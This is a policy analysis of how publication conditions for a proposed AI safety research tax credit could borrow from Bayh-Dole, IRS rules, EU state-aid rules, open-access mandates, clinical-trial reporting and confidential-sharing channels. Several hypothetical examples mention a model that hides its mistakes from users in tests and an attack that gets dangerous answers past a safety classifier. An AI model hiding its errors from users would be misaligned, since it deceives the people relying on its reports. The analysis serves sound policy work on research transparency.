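When a recipient keeps title, the government gets a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. An agency could use the detection method to protect its own systems, but the licence wouldn't let rival developers sell products that use the method. The recipient must also state in the patent that the government supported the work, which helps outsiders connect the invention to public money.

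The Act also favours American manufacturing. Under govinfo's *Preference for United States industry*, an owner can give another company the exclusive right to use or sell an invention in the United States only if that company agrees to make the resulting products substantially there. Agencies can waive this rule when domestic manufacture isn't commercially feasible. The rule would have little effect on a safety method that is only software.

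The most controversial power is the right to "march in". An agency can order the owner to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. The Act allows this in four situations:

- The owner isn't taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use.
- The owner and its licensees aren't reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
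- They aren't meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations.
- A company with exclusive rights has broken its promise to manufacture in the United States, or the owner never obtained that promise.

The health or safety ground matters most for AI. If a developer patented the best way of detecting cyberattacks and refused to share it, the agency could try to make the developer license it to rivals. The developer could appeal, but the Act automatically suspends an order during an appeal only if it concerns practical use, not health or safety. The licence would cover only the patented invention, so the developer could still withhold the code, training data and know-how that make the method work well.

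### Missing reports

No one knows how many inventions recipients fail to report. Agency officials and others told GAO that some recipients probably don't report theirs, partly because researchers may not realise they have invented something the Act covers.

Most agencies that fund research collect invention reports through iEdison, an online system run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The system has no step for recipients to confirm that an award produced no inventions, so an agency that receives no report can't tell whether the recipient had nothing to report or ignored the rule. NIST says that adding this step isn't feasible because iEdison doesn't have a record of every award, and that most awards produce no inventions.

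Some agencies check for unreported inventions themselves. The Department of Energy asks recipients to certify at the end of an award that they have reported every invention, and it searches patent records for any they left out. But this search can't find inventions that their owners keep secret. It can also miss patented inventions, because some patents omit the federal support or name the wrong agreement, according to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026).

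Recipients reported about 50,000 inventions through iEdison in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. They kept title to 56%, declined it for 21% and were still deciding on 18%. The rest were mostly unpatented research tools and biological materials. Large companies declined title to 28% of their inventions and small companies to 8%. The most common reason for declining, in 72% of cases, was that the invention had little commercial potential. Some recipients also said they preferred copyright or trade secrets to patents, particularly for software.

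Judging by these figures, patents would probably be an unreliable way to make AI safety findings public. The leading AI developers are large companies that mostly write software, and a good safety method may have no obvious buyer. If a developer decided such a method wasn't worth patenting, the public might never see it.

A contractor that doesn't properly report an invention can lose title to it. In *Campbell Plastics v. Brownlee* (2004), a small company had patented a gas mask invention from its work under an Army contract, but hadn't reported it on the required form. The company argued that it had already disclosed the invention to the Army in progress reports and drawings. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected this argument and let the Army take title, because the contract called for a single, easily identified disclosure. A tax credit could have a similar requirement,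 so that a developer couldn't qualify by scattering pieces of a finding across blog posts and technical reports.

### The power that no agency has used

According to GAO, agencies have received about a dozen march-in petitions since 1980 and refused all of them. Most sought lower prices for drugs or other medical technologies.

The best-known case is Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured patient up to $178,000 a year. Researchers at the University of California did some of the work behind it with federal grants. Petitioners argued that such a price broke the owner's duty to make the invention available on reasonable terms. The Department of Health and Human Services refused to march in, most recently in March 2023, saying that the drug was widely available and that march-in proceedings would take too long to lower the price effectively before the patents expired.

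In December 2023, NIST published a draft framework that would have let agencies consider a product's price when deciding whether to march in, but it gave no way to tell when a price was unreasonable. About 91% of the 51,762 comments that took a side supported the draft, but 98% of all comments followed one of nine templates, so the count reflects organised campaigns on both sides. All 52 comments from universities opposed it. Many universities feared that companies would stop licensing university inventions if the government could later intervene over prices.

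Supporters of using march-in rights over price point out that the Act defines practical use as making an invention's benefits available "on reasonable terms", which could include a reasonable price. IPWatchdog's *Analysis of March-In Rights Guidance Marks a Sad Day for the GAO* (2026) objects that the Act doesn't allow an agency to march in on a successful product because someone dislikes its price. No court has settled the question, because no agency has used the power. As of December 2025, NIST had no timeline for finishing the framework.

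The government has meanwhile taken more interest in what it can get from the inventions it funds. In August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened to use march-in rights against Harvard, which he accused of neglecting its duties under the Act. The next month he proposed that the government take up to half of the royalties from university patents on federally funded research (Chan and Tierney, *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal*, 2026). Robertson reported in March 2026 that the Commerce Department was considering using march-in rights for the first time (*US GAO march-in rule analysis angers both sides of debate*). The law firm Jones Day thinks the administration may be willing to use the threat of march-in as leverage over companies and universities that take federal money (*Unintended Consequences*, 2026).

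By October 2026, some people wanted the government to manage its research spending like a venture fund. In *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, Allen (2026) calls this a profoundly bad idea.

No agency has used march-in rights, but they may still influence the owners of inventions. Several people told GAO that the rights give the government useful leverage to get inventions onto the market. But universities also set deadlines in their licences and can end a licence if the company fails to develop the invention, so it is hard to know how much the threat of march-in adds. For a tax credit, the recent disputes also suggest that a developer giving the government rights over its safety methods would have to consider how a future administration might use them.

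### What a tax credit could copy

A tax credit is not a contract, grant or cooperative agreement, so a company that claims the ordinary research credit takes on none of these duties. Congress would have to write them into the law creating a safety credit. The table shows how each duty would apply to the detection method and the evaluation result.

| Bayh-Dole duty | Patentable detection method | Unpatentable evaluation result |
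|---|---|---|
| Report it to the government | Yes | Yes, if the law covers findings as well as inventions |
| File for a patent or risk losing title | Possible, but harsh for a partial subsidy | No, there is nothing to patent or own |
| License it to the government | Yes | No, but the government could get the right to copy the report and data |
| State that the public supported the work | Yes, in the patent | Yes, in any paper |
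| Report on its use | Yes | Of little value |
| Manufacture in the United States | Little effect on software | No effect |
| License it to others if the government marches in | Yes | No, others need to read the result and don't need a licence |

The statement of public support would be the easiest duty to copy. A developer could mention the credit in every paper or patent that came from the work. Outsiders would then learn that it had claimed the credit, and tax officials wouldn't have to reveal anything from its return. But outsiders still couldn't tell which results the developer had left unpublished.

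The other duties would be harder to enforce with a tax credit, because a company usually claims it after the year is over, for projects it chose itself. The tax authority may not know what the research was meant to find. A grant recipient, by contrast, accepts the terms before the research begins, and the agency has chosen the project, knows roughly what to expect and often employs specialists in the field. If agencies struggle to spot missing reports from projects they selected, a tax authority would probably do worse.

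It would also be hard to tell which inventions the credit had paid for. NIST warned in its draft framework that connecting an invention to a particular funding agreement can require a complex investigation. A safety method might grow out of several projects over several years, and the developer might have claimed the credit for only some of those projects.

National Law Review advises companies with other sources of money to develop their most important inventions privately and use government funding for other purposes. A developer could likewise leave its most valuable safety projects out of its claim, as the developer in the earlier example gave up the credit to keep its training recipe secret.

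Bayh-Dole applies even when the government pays only part of a project's cost, so a tax credit that covers 25% could in principle carry the same duties. But losing title to an invention could cost a developer far more than the credit is worth. Suppose a developer could claim $2.5 million for a $10 million project that produced a method worth $50 million. A 5% chance of losing title to the method over a missed deadline would be an expected loss of $2.5 million, which equals the entire credit.

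Congress could reduce some of these problems by making the credit more like a grant. A developer would register each project with an expert agency before starting and agree to report the results, even if it found nothing. The agency would then have the list of projects that iEdison lacks, and could ask for any missing report. If the agency could share reports of failed projects, other developers could also avoid repeating those projects.

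But registration would make the credit less simple, and agencies can be slow. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency took an average of 460 days to answer requests for more time to decide whether to keep title to an invention, while the National Institutes of Health took two days. A developer waiting more than a year for a decision might start the project without the credit or not start it.

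Congress would also have to decide how long the reports stayed confidential. Bayh-Dole protects invention reports so that the recipient has time to apply for a patent, and the application usually makes the invention public. The evaluation result would have no patent application to make it public. If Congress copied the confidentiality rule without setting a release date, an agency would know that the model hides its mistakes, but the people using it might never find out.

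## Publication rules attached to grants, tax exemption and state aid

The Bayh-Dole Act covers only inventions, but other rules on public support apply to research findings. The United States exempts research institutes from tax if they publish, the European Union lets governments pay a larger share of the cost of companies' research if the companies disseminate the results, and American agencies make grant recipients' papers free to read. Some American programmes instead promise companies secrecy, even when taxpayers cover the whole cost.

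### Tax exemption for research institutes

The closest precedent in US tax law applies to nonprofit organisations. Under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, an organisation can avoid income tax if it does scientific research in the public interest. Treasury Regulation 1.501(c)(3)-1(d)(5) gives three ways to meet that test:

- The results, including any patents and processes, "are made available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis".
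- The organisation does the research for the federal government, a state or a local government.
- The research aims to benefit the public.

The third route is broad. Research qualifies if the organisation publishes its findings in a form available to interested people. Research to find a cure for a disease also qualifies under a 1969 IRS ruling, with no mention of publication. The Treasury therefore accepts that research can benefit people who never read it. Research that prevents AI accidents might qualify on similar grounds, although the regulation doesn't mention it.

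The regulation also excludes companies' routine work, such as ordinary product testing. A developer's standard checks before releasing a model might therefore be excluded, even if the developer published every result.

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) explains what counts as publication when a company pays a nonprofit institute for research and owns the resulting patents. The institute must disclose "substantially all of the information" about the results that would be useful to the interested public, and a patent alone is not enough. It must also publish as soon as it reasonably can after finishing the project.

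The main exception is for patents. The institute can delay publication while the company applies for one, provided the company is reasonably diligent. It can't delay publication so that the company can put off its application and control when rivals find out, or agree to keep a process secret for business reasons. In either case, the IRS treats the project as an unrelated business, and the institute owes tax on the profit.

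That penalty is small. Suppose a developer pays an institute $10 million to study how models deceive their users, and the work costs the institute $9 million. If the institute publishes, it owes no tax on its $1 million surplus. If it keeps the results secret, it owes 21% of the surplus, or $210,000, which a developer that wanted secrecy could add to the fee. A developer that claimed a 25% credit on the same $10 million would lose $2.5 million if it broke a publication condition. An institute that did a lot of secret work would face a more serious risk, because it could lose its exemption altogether.

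Congress exempts the research income of universities and hospitals from tax whether or not they publish the results. Institutes that mainly do fundamental research get a similar exemption only if their results are freely available to the general public. The tax code therefore already contains a publication condition, but it doesn't apply to the organisations that do most academic research.

The 1976 ruling has no exception for dangerous findings. An institute that discovered a way to attack every current model would need another route to tax exemption if it didn't publish, such as doing the work for a government agency, which can decide what to release. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 65-60* concerns an organisation that did social science research for agencies, which usually cleared more than 90% of the material in its reports for public release.

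This precedent weakens the claim that a publication condition would be completely unfamiliar work for the IRS, which has had a publication test for half a century. An archived copy of the IRS manual for examiners explains when research is in the public interest. But no known figures show how often examiners read an institute's papers or decide that a paper leaves out too much. The institute's scientists also usually want to publish, and the secrets belong to someone else, whereas a developer claiming a credit would be deciding how much of its own secrets to reveal.

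### The European bonus for dissemination

The European Union has the clearest example of a dissemination bonus. Under its rules on state aid, which is government support that favours particular companies, a government normally needs the European Commission's approval before it grants aid. The General Block Exemption Regulation waives that requirement for certain types of aid. Governments used it for 69% of their active aid measures in 2024, according to the Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation* (2026).

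Article 25 of the regulation limits how much of a research project's cost a government can cover. A government can pay for all of a company's fundamental research, which is done without a direct commercial use in mind. It can pay for up to 50% of industrial research, which seeks new knowledge for developing or improving products, and up to 25% of experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into new or better products. The Research Council of Norway, which follows the same rules although Norway is outside the EU, reproduces the current text.

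For industrial research and experimental development, the limit rises by 15 percentage points if the results are "widely disseminated through conferences, publication, open access repositories, or free or open source software". Small companies can get another 20 points and medium-sized ones another 10, but the total can't exceed 80%. The table shows the most a government could pay towards a €10 million project.

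| Project | Kept private | Widely disseminated |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial research, large company | €5.0m | €6.5m |
| Experimental development, large company | €2.5m | €4.0m |
| Industrial research, small company | €7.0m | €8.0m |
| Experimental development, small company | €4.5m | €6.0m |

These are maximums, and a government can pay less or offer no bonus. Because of the 80% cap, disseminating the results of industrial research can add only €1 million to a small company's aid, compared with €1.5 million for a large company.

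A company that does not want to publish its results can refuse the bonus and still receive the rest of its aid. If publishing the results of an industrial research project would cost a large company €2 million, it would turn down the extra €1.5 million but could still accept the €5 million. For the same reason, the rule does not need an exception for dangerous findings.

The incentive to publish is weaker than the table suggests, because a company can earn the same 15 points in three other ways:

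- It can collaborate with a small or medium-sized company, with companies in another member country, or with a research organisation that bears at least 10% of the cost and may publish its own results.
- It can promise to license the project's patents and other intellectual property to interested parties in Europe, at a market price and without favouring anyone.
- It can do the project in one of the poorer regions that the EU treaties single out for help.

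A developer that meets two of these conditions gets no more than if it met one. So a developer that already works with a university on suitable terms gets nothing extra for publishing its own findings. Licensing may also suit a developer better, since other companies would have to pay to use the results. Larger joint projects involving at least three countries can get 25 points instead of 15, but they must either disseminate their results widely in at least three countries or offer licences.

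Article 25 sets no deadline for dissemination and doesn't define "widely". It also has no equivalent of the American requirement to disclose substantially all the useful information, so a conference talk that omits the most valuable details might be enough. An earlier rule, in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 70/2001* (2001), counted only technical and scientific conferences and peer-reviewed journals. The current list suits AI research better, because a developer may help others more by releasing code than by writing a paper.

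If a company takes the bonus and publishes nothing, the government has paid more than Article 25 allows. The extra aid then loses its exemption from approval, and the Commission can order the government to recover it. But a national agency would first have to notice that the results were missing.

The percentages may soon change. The Commission plans to replace the regulation on 1 January 2027, and Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER* reports that the draft adds a category of "applied research". The draft also drops the requirement to evaluate large aid schemes afterwards. Such evaluations could have helped show whether the bonus leads companies to publish anything they would otherwise have kept private, which no known study has measured. The text was still a draft on 28 October 2026, when The Guild, a group of research universities, commented on it in *Universities call for smarter State aid rules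 to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity*.

### Free access to papers from federal grants

American research agencies attach their publication rules to grants. In August 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy told all of them to make the papers they fund free to read as soon as a journal publishes them. A 2013 memorandum had allowed a delay of up to a year and applied only to the larger agencies. The 2022 memorandum also covers the data behind the papers. Agencies had until the end of 2025 to put their new policies into effect.

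NIH acted earlier, with a policy that covers peer-reviewed papers that journals accept on or after 1 July 2025. The researcher must send the accepted manuscript to PubMed Central, the agency's online library, which makes it public on the day the journal publishes the article. The policy ends the delay of up to 12 months that the 2008 NIH rule allowed, with no exception for publishers that want to keep a paper behind a paywall.

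NIH can enforce the policy because it usually pays grants in yearly instalments. If a paper is missing from the library, the agency can delay the next instalment until the researcher supplies it. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, since the paper is already in a journal and usually names the grant.

Open-access rules apply only after someone has written a paper and a journal has accepted it. A researcher who gets a disappointing result and never writes it up does not break them. If Congress copied this approach for AI safety, a developer would have to make its journal articles free to read but could keep its most important findings out of journals.

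A separate NIH policy, in force since January 2023, goes further by requiring researchers to submit a plan for sharing their data. They should release the data when they publish or when the grant ends, whichever comes first. Because of the second deadline, the policy also covers data from projects that never led to a paper. Researchers can justify withholding some data for ethical, legal or technical reasons, such as protecting patients' privacy. They propose these limits before the project starts, and the agency can question the limits before it pays.

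### Clinical trials as a test of enforcement

A 2007 US law requires those responsible for most clinical trials of drugs and medical devices, apart from the earliest small studies, to report a summary of the results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not anyone writes a paper. It applies to companies that pay for their own trials as well as researchers with public grants.

The summary includes the number of participants, their results on each main measure, and their side effects. It is due a year after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. A company still seeking approval for a product, or for a new use of one, can usually delay the results for up to two more years. The company must also post the trial's protocol, or detailed plan, but can black out trade secrets.

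The law has strong penalties on paper. It originally let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fine an offender up to $10,000, and a further $10,000 a day if the results were still missing 30 days after a formal notice. Those amounts have since been raised for inflation, but even at the original rate, a company that failed to report for a year after the 30 days could owe about $3.65 million. Federal agencies can also withhold grant money.

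Many results still arrive late or not at all. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported within the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported by September 2019. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, and sponsors of many trials complied much more often than sponsors of few. This is mildly encouraging for a rule aimed at large AI developers, which can afford staff to handle compliance. But drug companies need the FDA's approval for their next product, and AI developers have no similar reason to stay on good terms with a tax authority.

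Public funding did not guarantee compliance either. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 72 trials that NIH had funded. The researchers had reported results on time for 35, late for 12 and not at all for 25. NIH had continued to fund new research by people who had not reported their earlier results.

The FDA issued its first formal notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By then it had sent more than 40 preliminary letters. Through 2024 it had announced no fines. Even a large fine does little to deter companies that don't expect to pay it. With a 1% chance of the $3.65 million fine, for example, a company would expect to lose only $36,500 by staying silent, much less than an embarrassing result might cost it in sales.

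Outsiders know about these failures because the law also requires trials to register on the website, generally within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Anyone can compare the registered trials with the posted results and count what is missing. Tax returns are confidential, so outsiders can't do the same for the ordinary research credit. If a safety credit worked the same way, compliance might be as poor as it is for clinical trials, and the public could not find out.

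### Research support that protects secrecy

Some federal programmes protect research data from disclosure instead of requiring publication. The Small Business Innovation Research programme funds work by small companies that might lead to a product. Its awards normally cover the whole cost of the research and a modest profit, but the government must still protect the resulting technical data for at least 20 years.

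During that time, officials can use the data within the government but generally can't show it to the company's competitors. Afterwards, the government can let others use it on the government's behalf. The company must mark the data it wants to protect and may lose the protection if it doesn't. Before 2019 the protection usually lasted only four years after the end of a project, or five for defence work.

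Suppose a small AI company used one of these awards to build a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. Taxpayers would pay for all of it, but other developers might have no right to see the detailed design for two decades, by which time it would almost certainly be useless. The company could publish sooner, but the programme wouldn't pay it extra for doing so.

Cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory and a company work on a project together, offer shorter protection. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and expertise but can't give the company money. The two sides can agree to keep new results confidential for up to five years if the results would have been trade secrets had the company produced them alone. Secrets that the company brings to the project have no such time limit. NIST required members of its AI safety consortium to sign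 agreements of this general type, so some developers already know the model.

Congress protects this information because it wants companies to take part and turn research into products. A small company has particular reason to worry, since a larger rival could copy its method and reach customers first. A leading AI developer is less vulnerable to copying, but it also needs the government's money less, so it may be just as quick to refuse money that requires publication.

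### Why some supported research is open and some is secret

The government might require openness in some cases because it pays more of the cost, because universities do the work, or because the research is far from a product. The table compares the rules on each of these factors.

| Rule | What the public pays | Who does the work | How near to a product | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
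| NIH grants | Usually most of the cost | Mainly universities and hospitals | Often far | Papers, at once |
| Tax-exempt institutes | Tax forgone | Nonprofits, often for companies | Varies | Yes, after time to seek patents |
| EU Article 25 | Usually 25% to 80% | Companies | Middle to near | Only if the company chooses |
| Small-business awards | Usually the whole cost | Small companies | Middle to near | Not for at least 20 years, unless the company agrees |
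| Cooperative agreements | The laboratory's share | A federal laboratory and a company | Middle to near | Sometimes not for up to 5 years |
| Clinical trials | Often nothing | Companies and universities | Very near | A summary, usually within a year |

The share of the cost that the government pays explains the least about whether results must be published. Small-business awards cover the full cost of research and protect the company's secrets for decades, while a drug company that pays for its own trial must still report the results. The US government does not follow the principle that taxpayers should be able to read whatever they pay for.

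Publication rules depend more on who does the research. Academics lose little when their papers are free to read, but governments tend to protect companies' secrets or pay companies extra to publish. The rules also depend on how close the research is to a product, because a finding that a company could soon sell is worth more to its rivals.

Clinical trials don't fit either explanation. They are very close to a product and companies run many of them, but the law requires publication of the results because doctors and patients need to know whether a treatment is safe and works. Competitors learn how well the drug performed, but the law doesn't make the company explain how to manufacture it.

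An evaluation of an AI model resembles a clinical trial in this respect. A developer could report that its model hid mistakes from users in 4% of tests without revealing how it had trained the model. A safety-training recipe is more like the technical data from a small-business award, because a company developed it, it is close to a product, and a rival could use it immediately. A 25% credit would also leave the developer paying most of the cost, so the American precedents offer little support for requiring the developer to publish the recipe.

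The clinical-trial precedent supports publishing evaluations, but the requirement to publish trial results isn't tied to a subsidy, so a drug company can't keep its results secret by giving up a tax benefit. If people need an AI model's test results to decide whether to trust it, they need them just as much when the developer hasn't claimed the credit.

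## What would have to be disclosed, to whom and when

The law on clinical trials can require a summary because most trials produce the same kinds of results. AI safety research produces attacks, tests, training methods, software tools and many failures. For each of these, a publication condition would have to define what a developer must release, who may read it and how long the developer can wait.

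### How much a paper has to contain

Suppose a developer spends $10 million developing a way to train its model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, and the share of answers containing false claims falls from 12% to 3%. Congress could ask for any of four levels of detail about this work.

A summary would report the two percentages and the general idea. Readers would learn that the problem can be reduced, but they couldn't check the claim or use the method. A full paper would also describe the method, the tests and their limits, so other researchers could criticise the work. They might still fail to repeat it if the paper left out important settings. If the developer also disclosed its code and data, researchers could rerun the tests, provided the files had usable instructions and didn't depend on a model that only the developer can run.

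The strictest standard would come from patent law, which requires that a skilled reader be able to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. Because this standard depends on what a reader can do, a clear written explanation could be enough without the developer's own code. For an evaluation, the developer would have to disclose enough detail for a reader to repeat the test. Few readers could afford to retrain a large model, so the rule should require complete instructions but not proof that anyone has followed them.

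The table uses invented figures to show how the choice might affect a developer that would do the research anyway and could claim a 25% credit, worth $2.5 million.

| $ millions | Disclosure loss | Developer's gain from claiming | Other developers' gain if it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.1 | +2.4 | 0.2 |
| Full paper | 0.8 | +1.7 | 1.5 |
| Paper with code and data | 2.0 | +0.5 | 3.5 |
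| Enough for a skilled reader to reproduce | 3.0 | −0.5 | 5.0 |

The strictest standard would do the most good if the developer met it, because others would gain $2 million more than the developer lost. But the developer wouldn't claim the credit unless the rate were above 30%. At 25%, Congress would do better to ask for code and data.

If a summary is enough to qualify, the developer will write only a summary, which earns the developer the same credit as a full paper and loses it $0.7 million less. A summary could also be true but teach other developers nothing, such as "We trained the model on more examples of honest answers, and it became more honest." The IRS rule for tax-exempt institutes, which requires disclosing substantially all of the useful information, would be a better standard.

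### Methods that failed

Developers could read a duty to publish "findings" as covering only the methods that worked. The ordinary research credit is available for failed projects as well as successful ones. If a safety credit were too, a developer could claim it for a failed project without publishing the results.

Other developers would waste money on a failed method if the first to try it did not report the result. If five developers each spent $2 million finding out that a method fails, a report from the first could have saved the other four a total of $8 million.

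Publishing only successes can also make a useless method look good. Suppose developers run 20 separate tests of a method that does nothing, and each test has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one test will look like a success, and readers would see that result but none of the failures.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of conduct under which researchers would report failures as well as successes. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, one met Navaie's test for complete reporting, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. One person scored the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with complete reporting could be from about 2% to 40%.

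Navaie's code would also have researchers register their hypotheses and plans in advance. A tax credit could require the same, so that a developer couldn't quietly drop a disappointing project or change its definition of success. The report on a failure could be short, because other developers mainly need to know what the developer tried, on what kind of model, how it measured the effect and what happened.

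### The disclosure ladder

Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full, and developers will want to protect others for commercial reasons. Navaie deals with both through a four-level "disclosure ladder". The table shows how it applies to a newly discovered way of getting dangerous answers past a classifier.

| Level | What the developer releases | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, lawful data, test procedure and overall results | Everything, including the attack |
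| L1: public with redactions | The same, without sensitive prompts, model weights or attack details | How often the attack works, but not how to do it |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders | The attack, to researchers who agree to handle it responsibly |
| L3: delayed release | A notice and reasons now, the material later | A notice that the attack exists, with details after a repair |

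The vetted outsiders at L2 may be replicators, researchers who repeat the work to see whether they get the same result. They can tell the public whether the developer's claim holds up, even if the public can't see the evidence. Under L3, readers know that a result exists and can ask for it when it is due. The developer could also publish a hash of the withheld files, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. Readers could then check whether the developer eventually released the original version.

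Under Navaie's code, a developer that withholds material has to list it, justify withholding it, explain how outsiders can get access, and say when it will reconsider. A tax rule could copy those requirements almost word for word.

Each claim that publication is dangerous would go to a committee made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert. A company could replace the external expert with its own safety team when the knowledge is proprietary, but a claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named outside reviewer. The committee would record who could misuse the material, how much harm they might do and whether redaction would prevent it. Its members would sign an entry in a public log, and anyone who objected could ask for a second review by a committee in which at least half the members are new.

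The committee's questions all concern misuse, so it has no way to judge a claim that publication would cost the developer too much. A developer could put a valuable training recipe at L2 for commercial reasons, show it to one friendly university and collect the tax credit. Congress would have to decide separately whether commercial value can ever justify withholding a result.

L3 also has no final deadline, only a date for reconsidering the restriction, so a developer could keep renewing it. A tax law could require release after, say, three years unless outside reviewers agreed the material was still dangerous.

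### Where developers can already share in confidence

If a tax credit accepted restricted sharing, developers would need somewhere to send their results. Several channels exist or are in preparation, but they were not designed for research papers.

Government institutes in the United States and Britain test advanced models, often before release. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Access to a model can help officials find a flaw, but they won't learn from it which safety methods the developer tried and abandoned. *Great American Artificial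 Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would write the Center into law and have it help companies share information with the government.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in 2023. Its members signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum to detect Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the models' answers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. This shows that rivals will use such a channel when it protects their sales, but it is weaker evidence that they would share a safety method that one of them could sell.

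In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades, according to TechCentral.ie. He gave no details of what the work covered, as InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) points out. The companies also hoped to launch a safety standards body with no government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

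| Channel | Who receives the information | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Officials | Operating; developers take part voluntarily |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Operating |
| Cooperation between three laboratories | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Announced, but with no known commitment to share research |
| New standards body | Not yet clear | Planned |
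| Antitrust exemption for threat information | AI companies | Not yet law |

### Antitrust law and the proposed exemption

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. A developer that publishes a paper faces little risk under this law, but a private exchange of research results between the largest companies could look like collusion.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that developers face less antitrust risk when they share specific vulnerabilities, incidents and defences than when they discuss capabilities, training investment or release dates. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a safety evaluation of an unreleased model can reveal both a flaw and how soon the model will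 be ready to sell. A developer might have to remove the commercial information before showing the evaluation to a rival.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust damages companies can face over a joint research project if they notify the government of it, but it doesn't exempt them from liability. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this protection partial.

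Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The exemption would probably cover the attack on the classifier, but it might not cover the method for reducing false claims, which is as much a product improvement as a defence.

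Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured an AI antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But Senate Democrats blocked debate on that bill in July. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 1 December lawmakers were still trying to add other provisions to the final version. The exemption was therefore not law, and its place in the final bill was uncertain.

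The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share cyber threat information, expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. The House version of the same defence bill would extend it to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

Officials doubt that AI companies need a new exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allows for work on safety, and his department was reportedly considering new guidance. Lehane also said that OpenAI didn't need a waiver for its talks. But Mondaq notes that official guidance can't stop a private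 company from suing.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have separately asked for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. A tax credit would not need an exemption that broad. It could avoid most of the problem by having developers send restricted results to a government institute or to universities, which don't compete with them.

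### Who restricted sharing leaves out

Who should receive a finding depends on why the developer wants to restrict it. If the finding is dangerous, rivals whose models have the same flaw need to see it so that they can protect their users. If it is a trade secret, those rivals could do the developer the most commercial harm, and sharing it with them through the Frontier Model Forum could be nearly as damaging as publishing it. A university laboratory that signed a confidentiality agreement could check the result without ending the trade secret.

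Smaller developers may get nothing from a channel run by the largest ones. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argued that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could keep them ahead by letting them set rules for everyone else. Gomez has a stake as their competitor, but lawmakers and regulators have raised similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. If a tax credit paid large developers to share only with each other, public money would widen the gap between them and the rest. One remedy would be to open the channel to any developer that could keep the information secure.

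Academics would also lose access, which would prevent some of the later research that makes publication valuable. When access to DuPont's engineered mice became easier, much of the new work came from scientists who hadn't used the mice before. Nobody can identify such scientists in advance to put them on a list of vetted recipients.

Restricted sharing also weakens outside checking. If three developers learn that all their models have the same flaw, none of them has a commercial reason to tell customers. A tax rule could let them keep the details private but require public notice of the flaw.

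### Redactions in AI transparency laws

Existing laws let AI developers remove sensitive passages from some safety documents. These laws cover a company's safety plans and reports on its models, not its research in general, but they show how a redaction rule might work.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new advanced model. A developer can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. No official has to approve the redactions. The state's attorney general could seek the full version in an investigation, but someone would first have to suspect that the developer had removed too much.

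New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it allows redactions for trade secrets and security. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office could ask about a redaction, but developers don't need its permission before they publish.

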